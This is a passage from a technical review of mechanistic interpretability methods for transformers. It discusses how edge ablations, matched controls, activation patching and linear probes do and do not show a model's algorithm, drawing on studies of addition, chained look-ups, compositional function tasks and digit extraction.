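Splitting errors by input type can also show that one model solves two problems in different ways. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, trained a four-layer BERT, a transformer that reads in both directions, to fill in missing entries in 7 × 7 tables of numbers. The model had to output the whole table, including the roughly 70% of entries that were visible in its input. They then replaced every attention pattern with uniform weights. The mean squared error rose from 0.00009 to 0.0037 on visible entries, which is still small, and from 0.0128 to 0.2183 on missing entries.

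That last number, the trained model's error with uniform attention, is about what the best constant answer would give. The tables Gopalani and colleagues generate have entries with a mean of 0 and a variance of 2/9, so answering 0 for every missing entry gives an expected error of 0.222. Copying visible entries needs hardly any learned attention, but filling in missing ones depends on it completely. Shuffling the position information raised the error on missing entries to 0.57, which is worse than the constant baseline. A model that had merely lost information could still have answered 0, so this model must have been computing confident wrong values from the wrong cells.

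### The mistakes of an addition model

In an early attempt to match errors to parts of a small transformer, Quirke and Barez (2023, *Understanding Addition in Transformers*) trained a model with one layer and three heads to add two five-digit numbers. A question such as 54321+77779= occupies positions 0 to 11, and the model then writes a six-digit answer from left to right. Each answer digit depends on the two digits in its column and on whether a carry arrives from the right. The carry is harder to work out when the column to the right adds up to 9, because that column passes on a carry only if it receives one.

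Quirke and Barez disabled the heads at one position at a time, ran 164 questions, and grouped the wrong answers by which digits were wrong. Disabling position 12 produced 97 answers in which only the second digit was wrong, and the next most common pattern occurred 7 times. Disabling position 13 mostly caused errors in the third digit, and this pattern continued through position 16, which affected the last digit. They concluded that each position computes the digit the model writes next.

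That conclusion is right, but much of it follows from the architecture. A one-layer model has no later attention to move a result between positions, so damage at position 12 can hardly affect anything except the digit the model outputs there. Their test of the separate heads is better evidence about the algorithm, because any of the three heads could have done any part of the work. Replacing one head's output with its average raised the loss on questions without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while doing this to either of the others raised it only to 0.08. So the first head adds the digits in a column, and the other two deal mainly with carries.

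The intact model's errors also fit this account. For a digit in the middle of the answer, the three heads read the digit pair in the same column and the pairs in the two columns to its right. That is enough for 45 + 55 = 100, where the carry that produces the 1 starts two columns away. In 445 + 555 = 1000, the carry starts three columns away, in a column that no head reads for that digit. Quirke and Barez predicted this failure from their analysis and then found a high loss on such sums. The failure would barely have shown in overall accuracy, because only 6% of their questions involve a column that adds up to 9 and passes on a carry, and longer chains of such columns are rarer still.

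Quirke and Barez blamed the failure on the model's left-to-right order and assumed that so small a model lacked the time and capacity for long chains of carries. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) revised part of this explanation. It reports on 46 small models whose training data contained many more of the difficult cases. Twenty-nine of the models exceeded 99.99% accuracy, on numbers of up to 13 digits. These models still work from left to right, but they treat a carry as uncertain at first and narrow it down as they go, so the order was not the obstacle. They all share the same basic circuit but differ in which head does which job and in how much redundancy they have. An error pattern that links column addition to a particular head therefore describes one trained model. The causal evidence for the shared algorithm is fairly narrow, since it comes from patching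 on four worked examples.

### Accuracy against margin

Removing L1(3,2) from the 20-edge model doesn't lower accuracy, but the model does use this edge. Without it, C is still the top answer for A B C B by default, but its weight falls from 0.98 to 0.55 and its margin over B, the strongest wrong answer, shrinks from 0.96 to 0.18. If we treat the weights as output probabilities, the average loss over the two sequences rises from 0.12 to 0.41. A model can therefore use an edge without needing it, and accuracy alone can't show this. If the default answer were B instead, the single-removal test would classify the same edge as needed, even though its role in the model hadn't changed.

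Khan and colleagues found the same thing in a trained model. In Laya, each answer option has a short name and a one-sentence description, preceded by a marker token where the model computes the option's score. They cut the edges from each marker to its own description in all heads of layers 14 to 17, and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90.3% to 88.4%. They then paired each name with another option's description and counted the option with the right description as correct. On two held-out groups of these questions, the intact model was correct 23% of the time, and cutting the edges reduced this to 4%. The model therefore uses the descriptions, but it hardly needs them on ordinary questions, where the names are enough.

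With the names moved, the option with the correct name led the option with the correct description by a median margin of 12.2 logits (the scores before the softmax). Cutting the description edges increased this margin to 23.0, and cutting the edges to the names instead reversed it to −22.4. The whole distribution of margins moved, so the change in accuracy did not come from a few borderline questions.

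Average loss can also mislead, because a few inputs can dominate it. If the probability of the correct answer falls to one in a million on one question out of a hundred, that question alone adds 0.14 to the average, which is more than the entire loss of the intact 20-edge model. Reporting accuracy together with the spread of margins is safer than relying on either accuracy or average loss alone.

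### Matched controls and restoration

Cutting any edge disturbs the model a little, so accuracy might drop for reasons unrelated to the information that edge carries. A control is a second cut that is as similar as possible to the first, except for the information it removes.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) ran an unusually thorough set of controls for a single edge in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned a much larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to follow a list of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit without changing the written token, then checked whether the next state followed the changed bit or the original one. It followed the changed bit about 80% of the time and the original about 20%,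 a difference of 0.595.

They then masked 38 candidate parts one at a time, most of them attention edges into the position that predicts the next bit. Masking one edge in layer 22, which reads from the current hidden bit, lowered the effect from 0.595 to 0.035. Masking the second most important part lowered it only about a sixth as much. Masking a matched control edge, which led into the same position from the visible part of the state, left the effect at 0.59. Restoring the layer 22 edge's contribution returned the effect to 0.595. On a second dataset, masking the layer 22 edge lowered the effect from 0.525 to −0.050. Shih and colleagues identify this edge by its layer and positions but don't name a head, so it may be several edges in different heads.

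The control edge is the strongest part of this evidence, because cutting it with the same method, in the same layer and at the same destination, had no effect. Restoration adds less than it seems to, since putting back exactly what a cut removed should return the model to its original state, though it rules out side effects and errors in the code. A harder test copies in values from a different input. Khan and colleagues ran Laya with the original names, saved the vectors at the markers, and inserted them into the run with moved names. This restored less than 5% of the lost margin before layer 13, but at layer 16 it restored 90% on one group of questions and 70% on the other. The method did not guarantee this result, which is consistent with what their cuts showed about where information from the names reaches the markers.

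In the layer 22 experiment, when Shih and colleagues cut the edge but left the hidden bit unchanged, the model still predicted the next one correctly 82% of the time. They count this as a sign that the cut was specific, but it also means that the ordinary task doesn't depend heavily on this edge. The edge carries the changed bit to the output, and without a change the model seems able to get the bit some other way.

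#### Random edges

If an edge has no natural partner, researchers compare it with random edges. Almost any edge that matters will have a larger effect than the typical random edge, since 17 of the 20 single cuts in the 20-edge model have no effect on accuracy. It's better to choose random edges of the same kind. Shih and colleagues did this for a second version of their task. The best set they found had four edges and removed 0.532 of the effect, while a thousand random sets of four removed a median of 0.055. When they allowed only sets with the same types of source token, the median rose to 0.093. Their set still removed more than 99% of these did, but at least one random set removed more, so they don't claim that theirs is the most important set of four.

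Sometimes the controls do heavy damage too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) measures how well language models copy from earlier in a prompt by how much the loss falls when a random sequence of tokens appears a second time. Wang compared deleting two chosen directions from the residual stream with deleting two random ones. In most models the random deletion had almost no effect. In GPT-Neo-125M it destroyed 60% to 98% of the copying ability, so even a 90% drop from deleting the chosen directions would have been weak evidence that they matter more than others. Wang left this model out of the comparison.

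A clean random control shows that the choice of what to delete matters, but not that the damage is limited to one ability. In Pythia-2.8B, deleting two chosen directions destroyed 86% of the copying ability, while deleting random ones destroyed 0.2%. But deleting the chosen directions also raised the loss on ordinary text by 9.7 nats, so the model lost far more than its ability to copy. By comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats. Checking whether the directions are specific to copying requires a separate test on another task. In a small model trained on only one task, the closest substitute is a group of inputs that shouldn't need the edge, such as additions without carries.

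### Cutting the same route in more and more layers

A model can read from the same position in several layers, so cutting a route in only one layer may understate how much the model depends on it. In Laya, cutting the edges from the markers to the names in layer 16 alone reduced the share of answers that followed a misplaced name by 41 percentage points, more than in any other single layer. Cutting them in layers 14 to 17 reduced that share from 67% to 16%, and cutting them in all 28 layers reduced it to about 4%. Ordinary accuracy stayed at about 90% throughout. If it had fallen, the larger effect could have come from greater damage to the model.

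When edges are removed one after another, the size of each step depends on which edges are already gone, so it doesn't measure the importance of an individual edge. In the second version of the task that Shih and colleagues studied, they removed four edges in sequence, and the total reduction in the effect grew from 24% to 30%, 33% and 68%. Removing the last edge, in layer 23, added 35 percentage points, about half of the total, although removing it alone reduces the effect less than removing any of the other three alone. It matters so much at the end because the other edges are already gone, and a different order would have produced a different curve. The sequence does show that removing all four edges together reduces the effect by more than the sum of their separate reductions.

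### Correct context or the model's own answers

When an answer has several tokens, the researcher must choose whether the model receives its own earlier tokens or the correct ones. In teacher forcing, it always receives the correct ones, whatever it would have written. Each token is then tested separately, which makes it easier to link an edge to a position. But this can hide how much the damage matters in use. If a cut leaves each digit of a six-digit sum 95% accurate and the errors are independent, the whole answer is right only 74% of the time. If the model receives its own earlier digits, one mistake may cause others, and the score can be even lower.

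Shih and colleagues used teacher forcing for their main results and then let the model write its own sequence of states. In the version of the task with the single layer 22 edge, the next state then followed the changed bit 66% of the time, compared with 80% under teacher forcing and below the 70% threshold they had set in advance. In the other version the rate hardly changed, at 90% compared with 91%. These runs are not fully comparable, because the researchers counted only sequences that were correct up to the change, which were 46% of sequences in the first version and 77% in the second. They also tested only the changed bit. It is still unclear whether the layer 22 edge is just as decisive when the model writes its own states.

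### Cuts that improve the answers

Removing an edge sometimes makes a model more accurate. The simplest explanation is that the edge carried a signal favouring a wrong answer. When Khan and colleagues cut the edges to the names in layers 14 to 17, Laya's accuracy at choosing the correct description rose from 23% to 78% on held-out questions with moved names. On ordinary questions the names point to the correct answer, so these edges are not a defect in the model. They lower accuracy only on inputs that the researchers built to make names misleading.

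Even in the 20-edge model, the same edge can help on one input and hurt on another. For A B C A, the intact model gives B a margin of 0.68 over C. Zeroing L2(4,3) removes C as a competitor and raises the margin to 0.72. For A B C B, the same cut removes the correct answer. An average over both inputs would hide the cut's small benefit on the first.

In *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen3-1.7B a grid puzzle with solved examples and blocked the final position from reading the examples, five layers at a time. The correct answer became more probable when they did this in the early layers and less probable when they did it after roughly layer 13. They conclude that the examples compete with the answer early on and support it later, but they tested a single selected prompt and treat the result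 as exploratory. A small gain on one prompt could also come from the masking itself, which strengthens whatever the final position still reads.

### When a cut changes nothing

If accuracy stays the same after a cut, the model can do the task on the tested inputs without that edge, as long as all the other edges are in place. The model may still use the edge. The margin may have been large enough to keep the answers correct after the cut, as with L1(3,2), or another edge may carry the same information. The test may also lack the inputs on which the edge matters. For example, if the test contains only additions without carries, every edge that brings in a carry looks useless.

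A small test can also miss a small effect. If a cut causes no new errors on n random questions, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is almost 1% for 320 questions. Khan and colleagues also cut several other kinds of edge in Laya, such as those from the markers to the question. The share of answers that followed a misplaced name changed by no more than 5.9 percentage points in any four-layer window. This rules out anything like the 51-point effect of the name edges, but not an effect of three or four points.

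A cut may also be too weak to reveal anything. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues erased from the markers' vectors a single direction that a simple classifier could use to detect the correct name. The model's behaviour didn't change, but they could conclude nothing from this because a random edit had a larger effect. A null result is more convincing when the same method, on the same model and inputs, has produced a clear effect elsewhere. The cuts to the question edges meet this standard because the same operation had a large effect when applied to the name edges in the same layers.

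Even then, a null result shows only that the model doesn't need the direct route. Khan and colleagues stopped the markers from reading the text in all 28 layers, and ordinary accuracy was 90.3% with or without the cut. Laya's job is to answer questions about that text, so the markers must get the information some other way. It could pass through the option tokens, which can still read the text, or through two later attention layers, which process all the tokens and were not covered by the cut.

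## The view that a minimal edge set reveals the mechanism

Some researchers conclude that a few edges form the basic structure of a model's algorithm if the model keeps its accuracy with only those edges, loses it when any one of them is cut, and uses each edge for something a person can describe in a sentence.

The argument for this view is that only attention moves information between positions, so any algorithm that combines several tokens must use edges to do it. The keep-only test shows that the chosen edges carry enough information, and the single-removal test shows that each one is needed. A 12-layer model with one head per layer has 4,872 edges on a sequence of 28 tokens. If the few that survive have readable roles and form the chain of steps a programmer would write for the task, it is hard to believe that the model is doing something else.

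### Following a chain of look-ups

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) comes close to this ideal case. Its task extends the look-up in the 20-edge model to several steps. In the sequence C D … B C … A B … A, the model starts from the last A and finds that B followed the earlier A, then that C followed B, then that D followed C.

Each input interleaves four such chains, which makes 12 pairs and four final queries, or 28 tokens. Every symbol is a new random vector of four numbers, so the model can't memorise which symbol follows which. Muşat also shuffles the order of the chains within each step. For every query, the model must output all three later symbols in the chain. When he asked for only the last symbol, none of his 64 training runs succeeded. The score is the mean squared error. The numbers have a variance of 1, so a model that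 always answers zero would score about 1.

Muşat trained three models (A, B and C) with 12 layers and one head per layer, and all three reached an error below 0.01. He then worked out their circuits by hand in six steps:

1. Plot the attention maps of every layer for different prompts.
2. List the mechanisms that could explain each head's pattern.
3. Test these candidates by ablation, and choose the simplest one that keeps the error below 0.05.
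4. Repeat until every head has a mechanism.
5. Replace the patterns of all heads together and measure the error.
6. Ablate each remaining path separately to check that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

Only four heads in each model were useful. He replaced their attention patterns with one-hot patterns, which put all the weight on the position where he expected the head to attend, and gave the other heads uniform or identity patterns. With all replacements in place, the error stayed below 0.05. When he then removed a useful path, the error rose to between 0.17 and 0.89.

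Step 3 accepts only mechanisms that pass the 0.05 threshold, so each replacement was bound to do little damage by itself. The combined result is more informative, because twelve small losses could have added up to a large one. The largest error, 0.89, is almost as bad as always answering zero. Losing one of the three output symbols completely would give an error of at least a third, so the cut that produced the smallest error, 0.17, must have left some information about every symbol.

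#### The head that seemed not to matter

The first useful head in each model was an exception. It attends to the previous position and copies the first symbol of each pair into the position of the second, so later heads can find a pair by its first symbol. But when Muşat made this head's attention uniform, the error only rose to between 0.05 and 0.1. He suggests that the head enables the information flow in later layers rather than contributing directly to the output.

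This explanation fits his test, in which the later heads had hand-written patterns and so no longer needed the first head's information to find their targets. Freezing later attention makes the edge L1(2,1) in the 20-edge model look useless for the same reason. If Muşat's later heads had computed their own attention, the cut would probably have ruined every look-up. The hand-written patterns may also have limited the damage from his other cuts, because a failed first look-up could not send the next one to the wrong place.

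#### Four heads where three would do

A straightforward program for this task uses four heads. The first prepares the pairs, and the other three follow the chain one step at a time. Three heads are enough if some look-ups run in parallel. While the query A fetches B, the C in the pair B C can fetch D from the pair C D. The query can then collect C and D together.

All three of Muşat's models used four heads, though he points out that model A could have combined the work of layers 7 and 11. The three circuits were very different from one another apart from the first useful head. This partly supports the view, because the procedure recovered what training had produced in each model and not just the shortest solution to the task. The differences also mean that a circuit found in one model may not describe another model trained on the same task.

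Muşat also watched a circuit form during training in a fourth model, which had 24 layers and no feed-forward networks and followed chains of four steps. Its error rose from 0.031 to 0.045 when he replaced the attention patterns. The model learned slowly for about 450 passes through the data. Then heads in layers 14 and 21 began to work together, and the error on the first symbol fell. A head in layer 22 soon joined them, and the error on the second symbol fell. The same happened with heads in layers 23 and 24 and the last two symbols. This timing is separate evidence that these heads perform the task, since it doesn't depend on any replacement pattern.

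### Applying a function to new arguments

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, studied a task with a more elaborate algorithm. The prompt defines some symbols as colours and others as functions, then asks the model to apply a function to new arguments. For example:

- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink
- Question: A S B

In the second line, the function S outputs the colours of its third, first and third tokens, counting S itself as the second. So A S B should give blue red blue.

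The model has an encoder, which reads the whole prompt in both directions, and a decoder, which writes the answer and reads from the encoder. Each has two layers with eight heads per layer. The model correctly answered 94% of the test questions, which combined symbols and functions in ways that did not occur in training.

The circuit that Tang and colleagues found has six main heads. For the first colour of the answer, it works like this:

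1. In the definition of S, the first output colour, pink, reads from D and from S. By comparing their positions, the model can work out that pink stands for the third token. Two heads do this, one for each source.
2. The B in "B = blue" reads from the B in the question and picks up that it is third there. Another head passes this on to blue.
3. The decoder's first position reads from the first output colour in the definition and picks up "third".
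4. The output head looks for the colour that also carries "third", finds blue and copies it into the answer.

For the second colour, the decoder moves one place along the definition, picks up "first" and finds red. An earlier version of the study, *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025), presents the same procedure as a short program with a loop over positions, a readable form that few circuits have.

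#### How Tang and colleagues tested the circuit

They removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages. To find which encoder heads tell the output head where each colour belongs, they cut all but one of the output head's direct inputs and checked whether it still attended mostly to the correct next colour. This keep-only test measures the output head's attention, not the model's answers. In the other half of the circuit, several heads each supply only part of the information, so keeping one at a time did not work, and they removed one at a time instead. When they kept only the two heads from step 1, the position information still reached the output head, and removing either one disrupted it.

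In the most direct test, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information that the A and B in the colour definitions had picked up from the question, and left everything else unchanged. If the circuit is right, the output head should then attend to blue where it had attended to red, and vice versa. It did, while random shuffles of the position information had no such systematic effect.

The swap lowered accuracy from 94% to 76%. This is the largest reported fall for an intervention on the circuit, but it came from editing information rather than removing anything. Removing single heads throughout the model never lowered accuracy significantly, because other heads do similar work. For example, two other decoder heads copy colours into the answer. If the six heads were the only way to reach an answer, the swap should have made most answers wrong.

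The study therefore meets only part of the ideal case. The six heads have clear roles, and editing them changes the model's behaviour in the predicted direction. But the model does not depend on any single one of them, and Tang and colleagues do not report how accurately it answers with only these six left. They call the circuit sufficient, meaning that it can account for the behaviour by itself, and minimal, meaning that they pruned it until every head had a unique role. A keep-only test on the answers would show directly whether the six heads are enough.

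### Where a head reads and how it chooses

A one-hot pattern tests where a head needs to read, but not how the head finds that position. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) replaces some heads' attention with fixed patterns during training. A head with a fixed pattern no longer needs queries, keys or scores to find a position, and its output depends on the input only through its values.

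In that study, the pattern is the same for every input, but Muşat shuffles the chains, so some of his patterns must vary with the input. To write a one-hot row for the first look-up, he has to know which of four pairs begins with the query symbol. Finding that pair is the look-up itself, so his patterns supply a result the model would otherwise have to compute. His test shows that the model gives the right answer if its heads attend to the right positions. The original attention maps show that they do, but neither result explains how the heads select those positions.

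Finding the edges may be the hardest part of learning a task. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes transformers that learn tasks in which each output depends on certain inputs. In one difficult setting, a model made almost no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers increased its attention scores at the correct positions, training converged in under 1,000 steps. Someone who thinks a minimal edge set reveals the mechanism can take this as evidence that the edges are the main thing a model has to learn. But it also means that a researcher who supplies the edges by hand has removed much of the problem the model had to solve.

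Two different algorithms can even use the same edge. *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) studies a model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Suppose a function takes the variables load, size, files and last, in that order, and its documentation has already listed load and size. The model should continue with files. It can find size in the function definition and take the variable after it, or it can count that this is the third line and take the third variable. Either way it has to read from files, so a one-hot pattern that points to files doesn't show which method the model used. Heimersheim and Janiak are quite sure that it partly does both, although one would be enough. A prompt whose documentation lists the variables in a different order could distinguish the methods, because they would then choose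 different variables.

#### Reading the choice from the weights

In a very small model, a researcher can work out from a head's weights what determines where it attends. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) did this for a single look-up in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*. They trained a model with two layers, one head per layer and no feed-forward networks. For each layer, they multiplied the query and key matrices and expressed the result in terms of tokens and positions. Each entry gives the contribution to the attention score when one token or position attends to another.

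In the first layer, the largest entries link each position to the one before it. In the second, they link the current token to positions where the first head has stored the same token. The output layer then predicts the token that the second head retrieved. These entries determine the attention scores for every possible input, so they describe how the model selects positions to attend to, as well as which positions it attended to on a few prompts.

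Muşat and colleagues then simplified the architecture and proved that, under certain assumptions (including weights that all start at zero), training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways. Only three of these changes were large at the end of training. One makes each label attend to the item before it, one makes the query attend to the label whose stored item matches it, and one outputs that label. A model that could learn only these three also solved the task, slightly faster. This is about as complete as an account of a mechanism can be, but it covers only one look-up in a model with two heads.

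Larger models need other methods. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters labelling sentences with invented words such as "foo" and "bar" after seeing a few labelled examples. They patched keys and values separately to distinguish what the attention heads match from what they copy. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt for Qwen3-4B, 86% of the effect on the answer went through the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29. When they replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the other class, most of the effect went through the keys in those layers. So the heads select a label by the kind of sentence before it and then copy the label, whereas an attention map would show only that they read from the label.

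#### What happens between the edges

Attention edges also do not show what happens inside each position. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces how two-layer transformers predict the next state in a sequence. In one of them, the attention layers perform the familiar two-step look-up, but the information that guides them passes mainly through the first feed-forward network. A look-up does not need that network, so a researcher who knew only the attention edges would identify the broad algorithm but be wrong about how this model carries it out.

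This gap matters less in Muşat's task and in the function task, because every correct answer is in the prompt and the model only has to find and copy it. Tang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the function from the model's internal vectors, and these did no better than chance. Linear classifiers could miss a more complicated representation, but the result fits their account, in which the model follows positions and never has to store what a function means.

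The skeleton view is less convincing when the model has to calculate something. *Assign and Add* examines small transformers that add numbers given either directly or through variables. These transformers use the same feed-forward module to add the numbers in both cases. Attention edges can show how the numbers reach this module, but not how it adds them. Darade and Thorat's digit task raises the same problem because the model has to compute a digit that may not appear in the prompt.

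### Predicting new behaviour

A researcher can always describe an edge set in a way that fits the tests used to find it. The description is more convincing if it also predicts the result of a test that was not used in the search.

A minimal edge set can solve the task without fully describing the model. In the 20-edge model, the search found that three edges were enough for 100% accuracy and dropped L1(3,2). The remaining edges carry out a simple rule, which is to answer B if the last token is A and C otherwise. The intact model also looks up what followed B. The rule and the full look-up give the same answers on the task's two sequences. If a researcher lowers the default attention on C from 6 to 0.5, the intact model still answers both sequences correctly, because a match multiplies the weight on C by 40. The three-edge model then answers B to both and scores 50%.

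Comparing a set with random edges does not reveal this kind of mistake. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (2026) builds a small set of edges by working backwards from the answer after a single run of the model, then uses ablation to check whether the set matters more than random sets of the same size. This is a quick way to find promising edges. But L2(4,2) and L2(4,3) would also matter more than most random pairs in the 20-edge model, and those two edges are not enough for the task without L1(2,1).

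The swap by Tang and colleagues is better evidence, because their circuit predicted which wrong colour the output head would choose. They also trained a second model with three layers in each half, four heads per layer, and functions of up to five arguments. It reached 96% accuracy and had the same main heads, except that one head performed the roles of two heads in the first model. So the circuit did not depend on the exact size of the first model.

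They also report that accuracy fell to chance when they wrote the function symbol first, as in S A B. The circuit may explain this. In the usual order, the first argument comes one place before S and the second one place after it. In the new order, the first argument comes one place after S, where the model normally reads the second. But training never included this order, so a model with a different algorithm might have failed too. The result is consistent with the circuit but gives little reason to prefer it to other explanations.

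A numerical prediction is less likely to be right by luck. Gao and Gao wrote a formula for how much attention each head gives to the labels that match the new sentence, based on the number of matching labels and the total number of labels. They fitted its constants on prompts with twelve examples. With those constants, the formula correctly predicted the attention on prompts with one example per class, in both Qwen and Llama, but it failed on longer prompts. They found that each head gives a roughly fixed total amount of attention to matching labels, so additional examples only divide it further. They had identified which labels the heads attend to, but their formula for how strongly the heads attend held only over a limited range of prompt lengths.

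## The view that a minimal edge set shows only where information travels

Other researchers think a minimal edge set shows only which positions must read from which others, not what each edge carries or what the receiving position does with it. Khan and colleagues, for example, describe their knockouts as a way to find out where information must travel.

In the digit task, an edge from the digit of D to the output could carry D itself, the power B^D, or the finished quotient N/B^D. In all three cases, cutting the edge would ruin the answer, so the edge would be in the minimal set. But the model would have done most of the arithmetic before the edge if it carries the quotient, and would have nearly all of it left to do if the edge carries D.

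*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which examines how a language model assembles words that arrive in several tokens, describes the same gap. Its first experiments showed that attention in one early layer brings in information from a word's first token, "but not what that information is". Patching then showed that swapping in value vectors from another run accounted for almost the whole effect, while swapping queries, keys or attention patterns changed almost nothing, so the heads were reading from the same place in both runs but copying different information.

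### The textbook algorithm and the probes

Darade and Thorat give the most detailed case for this view. The digit their model must output has a short formula:

$$y=\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^{D}}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For N = 700, B = 16 and D = 1, the power is 16, and 700 divided by 16 is 43.75, which rounds down to 43. Dividing 43 by 16 leaves a remainder of 11, which is the answer. A model that followed the formula in stages would compute these numbers in order, perhaps at the position of the D digit, and then send the result to the output.

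For each of their three models, Darade and Thorat set aside 100 of the 1,000 numbers and 5 of the 29 bases for testing. The training data included all of these numbers and bases, but never paired a test number with a test base. The models' accuracy of 99.83% was measured on these unseen pairs.

Darade and Thorat looked for the stages by training linear probes, which are ordinary linear regressions that predict some quantity from the vector at one position and layer. They scored each probe by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always predicting the average. At the D digit, the probe for B^D reached an R² of 1.00 after the first layer, and the probe for the quotient reached 0.96 two layers later. The answer was easiest to recover at the second output position in the last layer, with an R² of 0.94. The quantities appear in roughly the order the formula needs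 them, and from these results alone someone could easily conclude that the model computes in stages.

Darade and Thorat ran two baselines. A regression on the raw values of N, B and D reached only 0.25 for the power and 0.50 for the quotient, so the probes were not just exploiting simple correlations with the inputs. The second baseline applied probes to untrained networks with the same design. The probes recovered the power and the quotient quite well, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Training closed at most 33% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for the quotient, compared with 89% for the answer. Much of what the probes found at the D digit was therefore there before training, which weakens the evidence for the staged account.

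A quantity is decodable if an outside observer can recover it from the model's vectors. It is causally used if changing it inside the model changes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives several reasons why a decodable quantity may not be causally used. A probe may pick up something that merely correlates with its target, as word frequency correlates with part of speech, and even if it has found the right quantity, later layers may never use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) credits Elazar and colleagues with making the distinction explicit in 2021. They deleted the information a probe had found and showed that the probe's accuracy poorly predicted how much worse the model became.

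### Masking one route from both ends

Darade and Thorat next masked the route from the D digit to the two output positions in more and more of the layers, which they number from 0 to 9. One sweep began at layer 0 and moved up, and the other began at layer 9 and moved down.

| Layers masked | Layers where the outputs can still read D | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–9 | 99.83% |
| 0 | 1–9 | 99.83% |
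| 0–1 | 2–9 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 3–9 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 | None | 32.06% |
| 4–9 | 0–3 | 99.75% |
| 2–9 | 0–1 | 91.04% |
| 1–9 | 0 | 35.06% |

With every layer masked, the score falls to about the 33% baseline of always answering 00. This is expected because the D digit is the last token before the output marker in the test prompts, so no other part of the prompt can attend to it and pass it on.

The upward sweep measures how well the model performs when it can read D only in later layers. With layers 0 and 1 masked, it still scores 73.08%, keeping about 60% of its margin over the 33% baseline. The downward sweep tests whether early reads are enough, and they nearly are. Accuracy barely drops when the model reads D only in layers 0 to 3, and it is still 91.04% when the model reads D only in layers 0 and 1.

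Either sweep alone would be misleading. In the upward sweep, the model loses a further 17 points when layer 2 is masked, so the late reads look important. The downward sweep shows that the model hardly needs them while the early reads are in place. Masking only layer 0 does no harm, but the model can do almost nothing when layer 0 is the only layer left unmasked. In both sweeps, the steep drop comes when layer 1 is masked.

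At layer 1, the output positions read the D digit's vector after one layer of processing. If they needed the quotient to be computed first, they would probably depend most on later reads, because the probes recover the quotient best after layer 2. Their need for the layer 1 read counts against the staged account, but not decisively, because the quotient is already fairly easy to decode from the earlier vector. The sweeps show when the outputs need to read from the D digit, but not which of the quantities stored there they use.

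### Patching what the route carries

To find out, Darade and Thorat left the attention route intact and patched the information it carried. They ran the output positions on a source prompt but had them read the D digit's keys and values from a donor prompt.

The first test used layer 1 alone, with donors that had the same N and B but a different D. The models gave the donor's answer 67.63% of the time and kept the source's answer 25.11% of the time. The rate of donor answers varied a lot by seed, from about 80% for two models to 43% for the third. The other nine layers were still delivering the original D, so a mixed result is not surprising.

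The main experiment patched all ten layers and used three kinds of donor, each with a correct answer different from the source's. If the outputs received a quotient from the D digit, a donor with a different N or B should have changed the answer, because the quotient depends on both. Instead, the models kept the source's answer on every prompt with either kind of donor. With donors that differed only in D, they switched to the donor's answer 99.84% of the time.

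The result for D is the least informative of the three, although it looks the most dramatic. Two prompts that differ only in D are identical up to the D digit, and in a causal model each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, so all the vectors before that digit are identical too. Once the first output position reads the donor's D digit at every layer, it receives the same inputs as on the donor prompt and must produce the same first digit. The same holds for the second digit as long as the first output position stays patched. This condition does confirm that the patch works, which makes the two null results easier to trust.

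Those null results are the main evidence for the argument because the architecture did not guarantee them. The D digit comes after N and B in the test prompts, so the model could have computed the quotient at D's position and passed it on. The probes show that something close to the quotient was there, but the output positions did not depend on it. However, Darade and Thorat report only whether the answer changed, so the experiment would have missed a case where a donor's N shifted the scores a little without changing the top answer.

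The training setup may explain much of this. Each training example was presented with N, B and D in all six possible orders, with a letter marking each field to identify it. The D digit comes after both N and B in only two of those orders. In the other four, the model can't compute the quotient at the D digit because at least one of N and B has not appeared yet. Sending only D from that position works in every order. A model trained only on the order N, B, D might well have learned to do more of the arithmetic at the D digit, so the result is better evidence about the gap between what probes can find and what the model uses than about how transformers in general extract digits.

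The pattern holds at another depth. In a single five-layer model trained the same way, patching the whole route again had no effect when the donor had a different N or B, and it changed 99.87% of answers when the donor had a different D.

Darade and Thorat point out that a transformer applies the same weights at every position, which may explain why training makes the quotient easier to decode at a position that doesn't need it. Weights that help the output positions combine N, B and D will also act on the D digit's vector, and may leave similar quantities there as a by-product.

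### Decodable but unused in a bracket task

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) also found this split in small models, on a very different task. They trained two-layer, one-head models on nested brackets of 20 to 40 types. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to identify the most recently opened bracket that is still open. In ( [ { } ] ), for example, the square bracket must close before the round one.

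Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. Deleting the directions that encode depth did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task, and deleting a few directions for distance barely reduced it. Deleting the same number of random directions did substantial damage, so the models could not tolerate just any deletion. But when Sharma and colleagues masked the one edge in the second layer from a closing bracket to its opening partner, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they masked a random edge.

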